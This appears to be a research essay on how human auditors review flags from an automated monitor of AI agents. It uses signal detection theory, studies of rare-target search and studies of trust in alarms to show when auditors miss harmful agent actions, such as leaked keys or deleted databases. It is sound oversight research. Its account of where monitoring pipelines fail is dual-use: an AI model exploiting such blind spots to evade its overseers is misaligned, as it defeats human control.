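A flag changes the odds, so it should also change how much further evidence a person wants. Robinson and Sorkin proposed the standard model of this in 1985, the contingent-criterion model, which Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out in detail. The machine gives its verdict first. The person then judges the evidence against one of two criteria, a lenient one if the machine has raised an alarm and a strict one if it has stayed silent. With H_M for the machine's hit rate, the pair's hit rate is

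H = H_M × H(person, after an alarm) + (1 − H_M) × H(person, after silence).

False alarms combine in the same way. When the auditor never sees unflagged actions, the last term is zero and the formula reduces to the product above.

The ideal criteria follow from the cost rule, with the odds updated for whether the machine raised an alarm. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) works through a case in which signals are as common as non-signals, a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, and the person and the machine both have a d' of 1. Without the machine, the person's best criterion, measured as ln(β), is −0.69. With the machine's threshold set slightly loose, it becomes −1.32 after an alarm and 0.31 when there is none. The gap between these two criteria depends only on how informative the machine is, not on the person's skill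 or the costs.

The gap is far larger for the example monitor. For an auditor with a d' of 2 and a cost ratio of 111, the ideal criterion is 2.25 for an action that no monitor has examined, 0 for a flagged action, and 3.40 for an unflagged one. At 3.40, the auditor would catch less than 1% of the harmful actions the monitor had missed. This matters even when the queue contains only flags, because an auditor who opens a session to check one flagged step also sees the unflagged steps around it, and would pass nearly all of them under the 3.40 criterion. But harmful actions may well cluster within sessions, in which case the steps next to a flag deserve more suspicion than the average unflagged action.

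The ideal criterion for flags also depends on the monitor's threshold. A flag is weak evidence at the 5% setting, where c should be 0.77, and strong evidence at 0.1%, where c should be −1.02. When an engineer tightens the monitor, the auditors should therefore become much readier to confirm flags, but the engineer may not tell them this. If they keep their old criterion of 0 after a move from 1% to 0.1%, they catch 84% of the harmful flags instead of 98%. Keeping it after a move from 1% to 5% would produce about 7,900 false alarms.

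People shift their criterion in the right direction after an alarm, but too little. Bartlett and McCarley cite several experiments that found this, and people also adjust too little to odds and stakes in tasks without a machine. In their own experiments, participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, using an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared the results with seven models of how two judges might combine their opinions. Participants performed about as well as the two least efficient models predicted, and far below the ideal.

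What people do instead is less certain. Anyone who sometimes defers to the aid will appear to have two criteria, even if they never adjust their own. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested this with judgements based on noisy numerical readings. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people shift their criterion on some trials and defer to the aid on others. Meyer and Kuchar also mention evidence that people separate signals from noise differently when an alarm is present, possibly because they look harder, whereas the simple model assumes no such difference.

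A more reliable aid may not solve the problem. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) gave 127 people aids of differing reliability for tasks of differing difficulty. Participants performed below the ideal throughout, and fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest. This suggests that some of the benefit of a tighter threshold or a better monitor will be lost unless someone tells the auditors how much more likely a flag now is to be correct.

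### When the auditor sees what the monitor saw

So far the auditor's evidence has been independent of the monitor's, meaning that among harmless actions, those that look bad to the monitor are no more likely than others to look bad to the auditor. Under that assumption two judges can do better than either alone. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, explain the rule geometrically. Independent sources of evidence lie at right angles, so their sensitivities add like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

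d'(pair) = √(d'₁² + d'₂²).

In one experiment, four gauges with a d' of 0.65 each gave a combined d' of 1.30. Together, a monitor with a d' of 3.6 and an auditor with a d' of 2 would reach a combined d' of about 4.1.

That figure requires the auditor to know the monitor's actual score. A bare flag carries less information, and Meyer and Kuchar found that the best achievable result is then close to

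d'(pair) = √(d'₁² + d'₂² − 0.3 d'₁d'₂),

or roughly 3.85 in the example. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good. Two detectors with a d' of 1 reach about 1.3 together, but if the machine has a d' of 2 and the person a d' of 1, the pair reaches only about 2.06. Meyer and Kuchar warn that adding a person to a much more sensitive machine can easily make the result worse, since even a modest error in how much weight the person gives the machine outweighs so small a gain.

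Overlapping evidence shrinks the gain further. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of r, and both share their full evidence, the combined sensitivity is

d'(pair) = √[(d'₁² + d'₂² − 2r d'₁d'₂) / (1 − r²)].

At r = 0.3, the example pair's combined d' falls from 4.1 to about 3.7. At r = 0.55, the ratio of the auditor's d' to the monitor's, it falls to 3.6, and the auditor adds no information beyond the monitor's score.

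Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this with people. Participants worked with an automated alarm to watch a system for abnormal states while doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The experimenters varied how readily the person and the alarm each reported a problem, and whether the information available to each was independent, partly independent or dependent. The more dependent the information was, the lower the sensitivity of the pair. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the information was highly dependent, and Elvers and Elrif thought real systems were probably closer to that condition.

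Auditors of AI agents probably share some of the monitor's errors, because both often read the same record of a session. If the record leaves out what a command did, or whether the user had agreed to it, both will tend to make the same mistake.

Overlap is also easy to miss in an auditor's results. Imagine an auditor who is a copy of the monitor with a stricter threshold, set at 0.1% instead of 1%. This auditor confirms 70 of the 90 harmful flags and about 1,000 of the 9,999 harmless ones. The hit rate is 78% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, which gives a respectable d' of about 2. But the engineer could have had the same result by tightening the monitor's threshold, without anyone spending 42 days reading. So the fair test of an auditor is whether the monitor and auditor together perform better than the monitor alone at a stricter threshold.

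An auditor is more likely to pass that test with evidence the monitor didn't have, such as the contents of the changed files, the project's history or an answer from the user. Reading the same transcript more slowly may help if the monitor misread it, but there is less to gain.

### Flagging more to be safe

People often advise setting a monitor's threshold low, because a human reviewer will catch the false alarms and nobody can recover a miss. Alarm designers have long reasoned this way. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers typically set thresholds low because they assume misses are worse than false alarms.

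Some of the better evidence for a looser threshold comes from Wickens and Colcombe. Student pilots did a tracking task, similar to keeping an aircraft steady, while a display warned them of other aircraft on a conflicting path. In one experiment, the alert missed 10 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms. In another, a looser alert missed 4 conflicts and raised 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less readily with the looser alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. In Colcombe's dissertation, however, alerts with more false alarms worsened both tracking and performance on a memory task across four experiments.

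Neither result transfers well to rare harm. In the pilots' task, 46 of the 80 aircraft were in conflict, so loosening the alert lowered its precision only from 78% to 72%. Loosening the example monitor from 0.1% to 5% lowers precision from 6.5% to 0.19%. The pilots could also see the aircraft that the alert had not flagged, so they could still catch conflicts it missed.

The two-stage model gives a better idea of what happens when harm is rare. Suppose an ideal auditor has a d' of 2, evidence independent of the monitor's and a cost ratio of 111, and sets the right criterion for each queue. Leaving out the time spent reading, the results are:

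| Monitor's false-alarm rate | Auditor's hit rate on flags | Harmful actions caught (of 100) | False alarms | Total cost, in units of one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 58 | 1,940 | 6,620 |
| 1% | 84% | 76 | 1,590 | 4,280 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 68 | 510 | 4,030 |

Even this tireless auditor catches less harm at the 5% setting than at the 0.1% setting. They keep only 61% of the hit rate they had at 0.1%, and they would need to keep 72% of it to catch as much harm. The extra flags hurt because a flag at 5% is weak evidence of harm, and the auditor can't tell which of the 50,100 flags are the 1,070 that the monitor scored as most suspicious. Showing the monitor's score as well would remove this problem, which is one argument for graded alerts.

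An auditor who keeps c at 0 in every queue catches more harmful actions at the 5% setting (82) than at 0.1% (59), but the 7,900 false alarms at 5% make the total cost more than twice as high. If the organisation can investigate only 500 flags, the ideal auditor catches 35 harmful actions at 5%, 56 at 1% and 67 at 0.1%. The relative difference is larger for an auditor who tries only to be accurate, who catches fewer than 2 at 5%, 8 at 1% and 26 at 0.1%.

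With the ideal auditor, the total cost is lowest, at 3,680, when the monitor's false-alarm rate is about 0.3%, which is not the tightest setting. If the organisation acted on every flag without an auditor, the best rate would be about 0.11%, with a total cost of 4,350. An auditor therefore justifies a looser monitor, as the common advice assumes, but by a factor of about three rather than fifty. At the 5% setting, the monitor and auditor together do considerably worse than the well-set monitor would alone. These figures depend on the tails of two bell curves, where a real monitor may behave quite differently, so the direction is more reliable than the exact percentages.

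Flagging more is better under some conditions, such as when the auditor is about as discriminating as the monitor or when a miss is very harmful. In the example, the 5% setting has the lowest expected loss of the three once the auditor's d' reaches about 3.6, if the evidence is independent. With the auditor's d' at 2, the 5% setting becomes better than the 1% setting when a miss is roughly 3,000 times as bad as a false alarm, or at a somewhat higher ratio if reading time counts. At a ratio of 3,000, the ideal auditor confirms almost half of the harmless flags in the 5% setting's queue, so the organisation also needs enough investigators to follow up more than 20,000 harmless flags.

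Both conditions assume that the auditor reads the last flag as carefully as the first, but fatigue makes that doubtful when the queue would take one person most of a year. A machine doesn't tire, so a slower automated stage, like the second one in Anthropic's classifier, could review a loose monitor's flags before they reach a human auditor. It would need better reasoning or different evidence, for the same reason an auditor does.

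*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* instead proposes policies that set a waiting time before responding to signs of an attack on a computer system. Acting on every signal is wasteful when attackers are rare, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. For agents, a loose monitor could start watching a session after one suspicious step and send it to an auditor only if more follow. That suits harm that builds up over many steps, but not a single command that deletes a database.

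Before loosening its monitor, an organisation can check the 72% figure on its own auditors by inserting known harmful cases into queues at both precisions and comparing the hit rates. The queues have to be realistic in length as well as precision, because a short trial would make the looser setting look better than it is.

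## How rarity changes human judgement

The cost rule gives the criterion an auditor should use at a given flag precision. Psychologists have studied the criterion people actually use, mostly through visual search, in which a person looks through an image for a target and reports whether one is there. They have found two opposite effects. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare. In prevalence-induced concept change, people widen a category to include milder cases when clear cases become rare. Either could happen to an auditor of AI flags, and which one does seems to depend a lot on the feedback people get on their answers.

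### Misses when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) made the low-prevalence effect widely known. They had people search cluttered displays a little like those baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* describes a similar experiment and also reports the false alarms, so readers can separate sensitivity from the criterion. Ten people looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothing, birds, fruit and vegetables. They had no time limit and got no feedback, but a notice before each set of 200 displays gave the prevalence as high, medium or low.

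| Prevalence | Targets missed | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 |

The last two columns are approximate because they apply the earlier formulas to group averages, and the 0.06% is based on only about six false alarms. Still, the results clearly show that people could tell tools from other objects equally well at every prevalence, and that only their criterion changed.

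With costs held constant, the ideal rise in c as prevalence falls from 50% to 2% is ln(49)/3.7, or about 1.04. These people's criterion rose by 0.78, three-quarters of the ideal, which is close to the fraction Zheng and colleagues found when they varied the odds in their dots task. Missing 31% of rare targets is therefore fairly sensible if the aim is to give as many correct answers as possible, but that wasn't the aim here. The instructions compared the task to airport security, where no dangerous item should get past, and warned people not to slip into answering "absent" automatically, but their miss rate still tripled.

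Any one kind of harm may also be much rarer than harm in general. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which is summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. If nine of the 90 harmful flags in the example queue involve leaked passwords, password leaks make up 0.09% of the queue. An auditor who reliably catches deleted files could still miss most of those leaks. Players had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap, but the auditor would have the same problem.

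### Looking for less time and demanding more

Someone searching an image can miss a target without ever looking at it. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, therefore proposed that prevalence moves two thresholds. One is the criterion, which people apply to each item they look at. The other is a quitting threshold, which determines how long they go on looking before they answer that nothing is there. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence from each item and also give up sooner. The hit rate is then a product:

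hit rate = share of targets reached before quitting × share of reached targets called targets.

For an auditor, quitting early means dismissing a flag before reading as far as the step that shows the harm. An auditor with a d' of 2 and a c of 0 confirms 84% of harmful flags and 16% of harmless ones. If they start dismissing one flag in five before they get to the relevant step and judge the rest as before, both rates fall by a fifth, to 67% and 13%. A manager who calculated d' and c from those rates would get 1.59 and 0.35, and might mistake the reduced reading for lower skill and a stricter threshold. The manager could detect the early quitting only from a record of how long auditors spend on each flag, or how far they scroll.

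The habit of answering quickly can't by itself explain why people's criterion shifts with prevalence. A simpler explanation of the low-prevalence effect would be that when nearly every answer is "absent", people get used to giving it quickly, and quick answers are more often wrong. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this by putting targets in 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search. False alarms rose, as they should if the criterion had become more lenient, but people gave the now-routine "present" answer no faster than before. Wolfe and Van Wert also found that people's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" both changed with prevalence, while their d' and the time they took to answer "present" did not.

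Researchers still argue about the quitting threshold. For dynamic search, where the display changes while people look at it, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects that half of the model.

### The hasty-finger account

Fleck and Mitroff had a different explanation: they thought that people often see the rare target but have already pressed the key for "absent". To test this, they gave a second group of ten people a key for reversing their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets at the three prevalence levels, much like the first group. After corrections, it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. People used the key almost entirely to correct misses. In the first group, which had no such key, people slowed down by about 0.16 seconds right after missing a rare target, although they saw no feedback on the screen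 about the mistake.

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves, but a study of ten people is too small to support that. The rise in misses from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but a study of that size could easily fail to detect a real doubling. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) later found that people frequently miss some types of rare target even in correctable search. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, also say that motor errors have not worked as a general explanation of the prevalence effect.

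Hasty answers may explain misses in fast tasks. Fleck and Mitroff's participants, students looking for tools, spent less than three seconds on a display on average, and baggage screeners spend three to five on a bag. Radiologists typically take 30 to 90 seconds over a scan, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste explains radiologists' misses. An auditor who reads a flag for two minutes is more like a radiologist. A developer who clicks through a permission prompt every ten seconds is more like the students, and might benefit from being able to undo the last approval before the agent acts on it.

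### The 2026 meta-analysis

Two groups of ten people are too few to establish the size of an effect. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, people searched for targets at both a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). An earlier meta-analysis by the psychologist Todd Horowitz covered 37 comparisons from 13 publications and did not look at feedback.

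Caruso and colleagues expressed each shift as Hedges' g, the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value, so a negative g for the criterion means people were stricter when targets were rare.

| | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Range expected for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
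| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

When targets were rare, people became much stricter about calling something a target, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. Allowing for real differences between studies, as the last column does, a new study should almost always find a stricter criterion at low prevalence, but the shift could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

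A g of −1.80 means that c rises by 1.8 times the standard deviation of participants' criteria. If that standard deviation were 0.4, for instance, c would rise by about 0.7, which is close to the 0.78 in the tool search.

The shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right than when they received no feedback. The confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the extra shift could be very small or larger than the average effect. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of trials had no detectable influence, but all six estimates of their effect came from a single publication. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, between types of image, or between tasks with and without time limits.

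The shift also grew by 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. This slope is hard for auditors to use because, taken literally, it implies that a fall in flag precision from 1% to 0.1%, a difference of only 0.9 of a percentage point, hardly matters. The cost rule depends on the odds, so under it the same fall should raise the ideal c by 1.15 for an auditor with a d' of 2. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis were between 2% and 5%, and none was below 1%, so the pooled data can't settle whether the slope or the cost rule is closer to the truth. The results for ultra-rare items suggest that people keep responding to rarity well below 1%.

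The average shift of −1.80 is probably too large. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, and Egger's test, which checks for this pattern, was significant (p = 0.013). This can happen when researchers leave small studies with weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think that differences in study design are a more likely reason, and that a few missing null results would not overturn the finding. They are surely right about the direction of the shift, but its size is less certain because they could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The other publications did not report enough data. They also warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect in workplaces, where people seldom find out immediately whether they were right.

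### Real mammograms, planted cancers

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the low-prevalence effect among experts doing their own jobs. They gave 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without fictitious names and records, then inserted them into the normal screening work of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1% of the workload. Fourteen radiologists took part, and each case went to one of them. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases, half of them cancers, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

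The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one radiologist. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

These rates give a criterion of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, a shift in the same direction as in the search experiments. d' was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. Radiologists could have stopped looking sooner in the clinic or been interrupted during the working day. The drop might also be due to chance, since there were only 50 cases of each kind.

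The two phases differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues could not change prevalence alone, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer, and having them read thousands of normal cases in a laboratory would be too expensive. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. Memory is also an unlikely explanation, since the result was the same without the cases that a radiologist had seen in both phases.

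In a 2003 laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence made no difference to how well radiologists separated abnormal images from normal ones. When they reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as they would if the criterion had shifted. These results fit the meta-analysis, in which rarity affected the criterion but had no reliable effect on sensitivity.

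Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* includes an estimate by a researcher on the clinic study that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. It adds that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this effect, so reminding them that a rare target is important does not help much. The failed warning in the tool search supports that.

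The radiologists may not have been making a mistake. Evans and colleagues point out that caution about rare events is usually wise. If the costs of errors stay the same, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% should raise the ideal criterion by ln(99)/d', or nearly 3 at these radiologists' sensitivity. Theirs rose by about 0.4. The clinic results correspond to treating a missed cancer as roughly 80 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, so a 30% miss rate is too high only if the true ratio is higher than that. For auditors too, part of the rise in misses when precision falls follows from the cost rule. An organisation can only tell whether its auditors have become too strict by comparing their criterion with the one implied by its own cost ratio.

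### Categories that widen

All of these experiments had targets with a definite identity, such as a tool or a biopsy-confirmed tumour. Harmful agent actions are often less clear-cut. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) studied how rarity affects categories with vague boundaries. It found that as examples of a category became rarer, people expanded the category to include borderline cases they had previously excluded.

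In their first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the other group, the share from the blue end fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. The second group began to call dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements did not change.

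Levari and colleagues then tried to prevent the effect. They told some people that blue dots would definitely become less common. They told others to judge the same dot the same way throughout, and offered some of them $10 for being among the five most consistent. They also made the change abrupt instead of gradual. People still widened their category of blue every time. When blue dots became more common instead, people narrowed it. In a sixth study, students began to see fairly neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare.

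The seventh study is the most relevant to auditors, because it used written text. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments on people. The proposals averaged 25 words, about the length of a short description of a flag. Several hundred other people had rated how ethical each one was. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant, describe it as a natural remedy for itching and record their reaction when it caused itching. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students were rejecting ambiguous proposals they would have approved at the start. Students who saw a steady third of unethical proposals judged the ambiguous ones as before.

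Many flags are ambiguous in a similar way. An agent might edit a configuration file slightly outside the folder it was asked to work in, or delete a temporary branch that the user had mentioned but not named. If serious incidents became rare, perhaps because the agents had improved, auditors might begin confirming actions like these. That would add false alarms and distort the organisation's statistics. If auditors confirmed 60 flags a month before and after the improvement, a manager would see no progress, although the later 60 might be much milder. Levari and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with social problems, where a widening definition conceals how far the problem has declined.

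Levari and colleagues gave no feedback in any of these studies, and could hardly have done so, because "is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer.

### How feedback reverses the direction

Lyu and colleagues, including Levari, suspected that the missing feedback explained why rarity made people lenient in one line of research and strict in the other. They repeated the dots task online with 60 people and analysed the data from 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. People became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback, and more willing to call the same colours blue when they didn't.

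Lyu and colleagues think that people try, perhaps unconsciously, to behave in the same way throughout a task, and that feedback changes what they can keep track of. Suppose someone calls 85% of blue dots and 15% of purple dots blue. When half of the dots are blue, half of their answers are "blue", and their errors are evenly split between misses and false alarms. When only 10% of the dots are blue, the same person calls 22% of dots blue, and 90% of their errors are false alarms. Their judgement hasn't changed, so they don't need to correct it. But without feedback, they may notice that they are saying "blue" much less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and start calling dots blue more readily. With feedback, they notice that nearly all of their errors are false alarms, and start calling dots blue less readily.

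With feedback, people also missed some of the bluest dots, which they could easily recognise. A stricter criterion should mainly affect borderline cases, so it was probably not the only cause. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people were answering too quickly, which fits the quitting threshold explanation. This kind of miss would be more worrying for auditors, since it includes harm that is obvious to anyone who reads the record.

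A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the dots with shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again made people strict. People became more lenient without feedback only if they did that part of the experiment first. Those who started with feedback kept their strict criterion after it stopped. An auditor who trains on cases with immediate feedback might therefore bring a strict criterion to the real queue, at least at first.

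### Weaker effects in search

Other studies mostly show that feedback makes people stricter. Few have found that people without it become clearly more lenient. Caruso and colleagues summarise several of them:

| Task | With feedback, when targets are rare | Without feedback, when targets are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Judging skin lesions | stricter | slightly more lenient |
| Matching unfamiliar faces | stricter | no low-prevalence effect |
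| Spotting road hazards | stricter | no low-prevalence effect |
| Identifying abnormal blood cells | stricter | no significant shift |

Experts and novices behaved alike in the blood-cell study. Lyu and colleagues also describe a study in which fingerprint examiners became stricter with feedback, but neither stricter nor more lenient without it.

In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) used a classic laboratory task, searching for a letter T among Ls. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when 20% of displays contained one than when 80% did, and they gave up sooner on displays without a target. Another 98 people, who received no feedback, showed no reliable change in misses or in how soon they gave up, but they made more false alarms at 20%. Cox reads the extra false alarms as a form of concept change. If so, the change is mild,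 because people didn't find more of the targets.

The effect may be weaker because a category can widen only where its boundary is vague. People can gradually come to see a purplish dot as blue, but the letter T is unambiguous, and a doctor's idea of an abnormal cell comes from years of training. Auditors review flags in both clear and vague categories. Sending a private key to an unknown server is harmful on any definition, so auditors are unlikely to widen that category much. They have far more room to widen a category like "slightly beyond what the user wanted". Showing people examples may not be enough to keep such a category stable, since examples did not change the direction of the shift in Lyu and colleagues' control experiments.

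Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's tool search missed three times as many targets when tools were rare, even though they got no feedback. They knew roughly how rare tools were because a notice gave the prevalence level before each set. Feedback may matter largely because it teaches people the base rate, which is how Papesh and colleagues explained their face-matching results and Kantner and colleagues explained those of the patrol task. People who already know the base rate don't need feedback to become strict.

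This explanation does not easily account for Levari and colleagues' second study, in which people widened their category of blue even though they knew that blue dots would become rarer. But they knew only the direction of the change, and they were judging a colour with no fixed boundary. No experiment has yet separated the effect of knowing the base rate from the effect of having a clear definition.

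### Predictions for auditors

Suppose an organisation tells its auditors after every flag whether their verdict was right. Of the 10,089 messages the auditor in the opening example would receive, 9,499 would be about correct dismissals, 500 about false alarms and 18 about misses. About 97% of the errors would be false alarms, an even more lopsided record than in the dots experiment. Regular confirmation that dismissed flags were harmless should therefore make auditors stricter and cause them to miss more.

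Few organisations could give such complete feedback. They are more likely to pass on the results of investigations, which cover only the flags that auditors confirmed. The same auditor would hear about the 72 hits and 500 false alarms but not the 18 misses. Every mistake the auditor heard about would be a false alarm, so the pressure towards strictness could be as great as with full feedback, or greater.

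Investigations take days, and this delay might weaken the effect of feedback on an auditor's criterion. Caruso and colleagues cite evidence that delayed feedback disrupts unconscious learning but leaves deliberate learning intact. If the low-prevalence effect comes from unconscious learning, a weekly report would shift the criterion less than an instant message. But an auditor can also draw a deliberate conclusion from a report that 87% of confirmed flags were harmless. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues listed delayed and incomplete feedback as questions for future research.

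Without feedback, auditors may keep the same criterion, or they may stretch the meaning of "harmful". Auditors who have been told the flag precision, or who have worked in the queue for a while, are in much the same position as the people in the tool search, and will probably become stricter even without feedback. New auditors who don't know how many flags are real are the most likely to widen the category.

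| What auditors learn | Likely change when harm is rare | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each verdict was right, immediately | Stricter, with some obvious harm missed | Many search and category experiments |
| Outcomes of confirmed flags only, after a delay | Probably stricter | No direct test |
| Flag precision, but no outcomes | Probably stricter, by a smaller amount | The tool search |
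| Neither precision nor outcomes | Little change, or a wider meaning of "harmful" | Dots, research proposals, letter search |

The size of the shift matters as well as its direction. For an auditor with a d' of 2 and a cost ratio of 111, the ideal c in the example queue is 0. If rarity raised c by 0.4, about as much as it did for the radiologists, the auditor would catch 65 of the 90 harmful flags instead of 76, and the total cost of errors would be about 12% above the minimum. If c rose by 0.78, as in the tool search, the auditor would catch 53, and the cost would be 42% above the minimum. If the auditor became more lenient and c fell to −0.3, they would catch 81, but false alarms would rise from about 1,590 to 2,420, and the cost would be 7% above the minimum. At this cost ratio, a moderate widening of the category does less damage than a large rise in strictness, but this might not hold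 for an organisation that can investigate only 500 flags.

Feedback seems to do harm when nearly every error it reveals is a false alarm. An organisation can change the mix of errors, for instance by inserting cases with known answers. Withholding feedback just to keep auditors lenient would be a poor solution, because they would also lose the chance to learn from their mistakes.

All of these predictions extrapolate from images and simple categories to written records. Lyu and colleagues note that the low-prevalence effect also appears when people judge single items instead of searching a display, which is a little closer to an auditor's work. But a dot appears for half a second and gives people nothing to reason about. An auditor can reread a command, check it against the user's request and write down a reason for the verdict, and any of these might reduce the influence of rarity. Auditors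 also know that a monitor has already selected every item they see, while the dots and the displays of tools were not preselected.

Among these experiments, only the study of research proposals directly tested judgements of written text, and it had no feedback condition and no correct answers. Nobody appears to have tested how rarity and feedback together affect people judging code, system logs or records of agents' actions.

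One likely reason is the amount of reading required. Detecting a difference between miss rates of 30% and 12% takes about 76 harmful items in each condition, by the usual formula for 80% power. At a precision of 1%, each condition would need about 7,600 flags, or about 250 hours of reading at two minutes a flag, so comparing feedback with no feedback would take about 500 hours. A pilot at 5% precision would need about a fifth of the reading. Most of the search experiments used a prevalence near 5%, so the pilot would at least show whether their results hold for text.

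## How trust in the monitor changes judgement

People miss rare targets even when they search alone, but an auditor also has to consider the monitor's output, which includes the flag itself and often a score or a highlighted step. How much weight the auditor gives this output depends on how much they trust the monitor, and their daily work gives them a skewed picture of its reliability. In the example queue, the auditor sees 9,999 false alarms but none of the ten harmful actions that the monitor missed.

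### Compliance and reliance

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer divided trust in an alarm into compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. For example, a driver complies with a collision warning by braking, and relies on the warning system by looking away from the road because it has given no warning.

In the contingent-criterion model, compliance is the drop in a person's criterion after an alarm, and reliance is the rise when there is no alarm. Some of each is appropriate. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the ideal amounts, measured in ln(β), were 0.63 for compliance and 1.00 for reliance.

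Wickens and Colcombe explain that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance. Auditors constantly see the monitor's false alarms but almost never learn of its misses, so their compliance should decline while their reliance stays high.

An auditor who sees only flags still relies on the monitor when they skip the unflagged steps in a session or take a low score as a sign that a flag is harmless. Too little compliance and too much reliance both lead this auditor to dismiss flags.

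### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the loss of compliance that follows repeated false alarms. The student pilots in the cockpit experiments complied less readily with the looser alert, although 72% of its warnings were correct. In some air traffic control systems, most alarms are false. Wickens and Colcombe think that operators usually check such alarms, but late. A late check does little harm if the system holds the agent's action until an auditor reviews it, but if the action has already run, the check could come after the damage.

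An auditor is right to comply somewhat less with flags from a looser monitor, because each flag is weaker evidence. False alarms distort the auditor's judgement only if compliance falls further than the odds justify.

One way it can fall too far is probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most participants in a laboratory task did this. If 75% of alarms were true, they responded to roughly 75% of all alarms.

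An auditor who matched their response rate to the monitor's precision of 0.89% would act on only 90 of the 10,089 flags. If they opened 90 flags at random and dismissed the rest unread, they would find 0.8 harmful ones on average. If they read every flag and confirmed the 90 that looked worst, an auditor with a d' of 2 would catch 28 harmful flags and make 62 false alarms. This is a c of 1.5, which would be right only if a miss were about 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 111 times as bad, the ideal auditor would confirm about 1,660 flags, or 16% of the queue.

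Matching also reverses the effect of making the monitor more cautious:

| Monitor's false-alarm rate | Flag precision | Harmful actions sent to the auditor | Caught by matching | Caught by the ideal auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.5% | 70 | 39 | 68 |
| 1% | 0.89% | 90 | 28 | 76 |
| 5% | 0.19% | 97.5 | 17 | 58 |

The matching auditor catches fewer harmful actions each time the monitor sends more.

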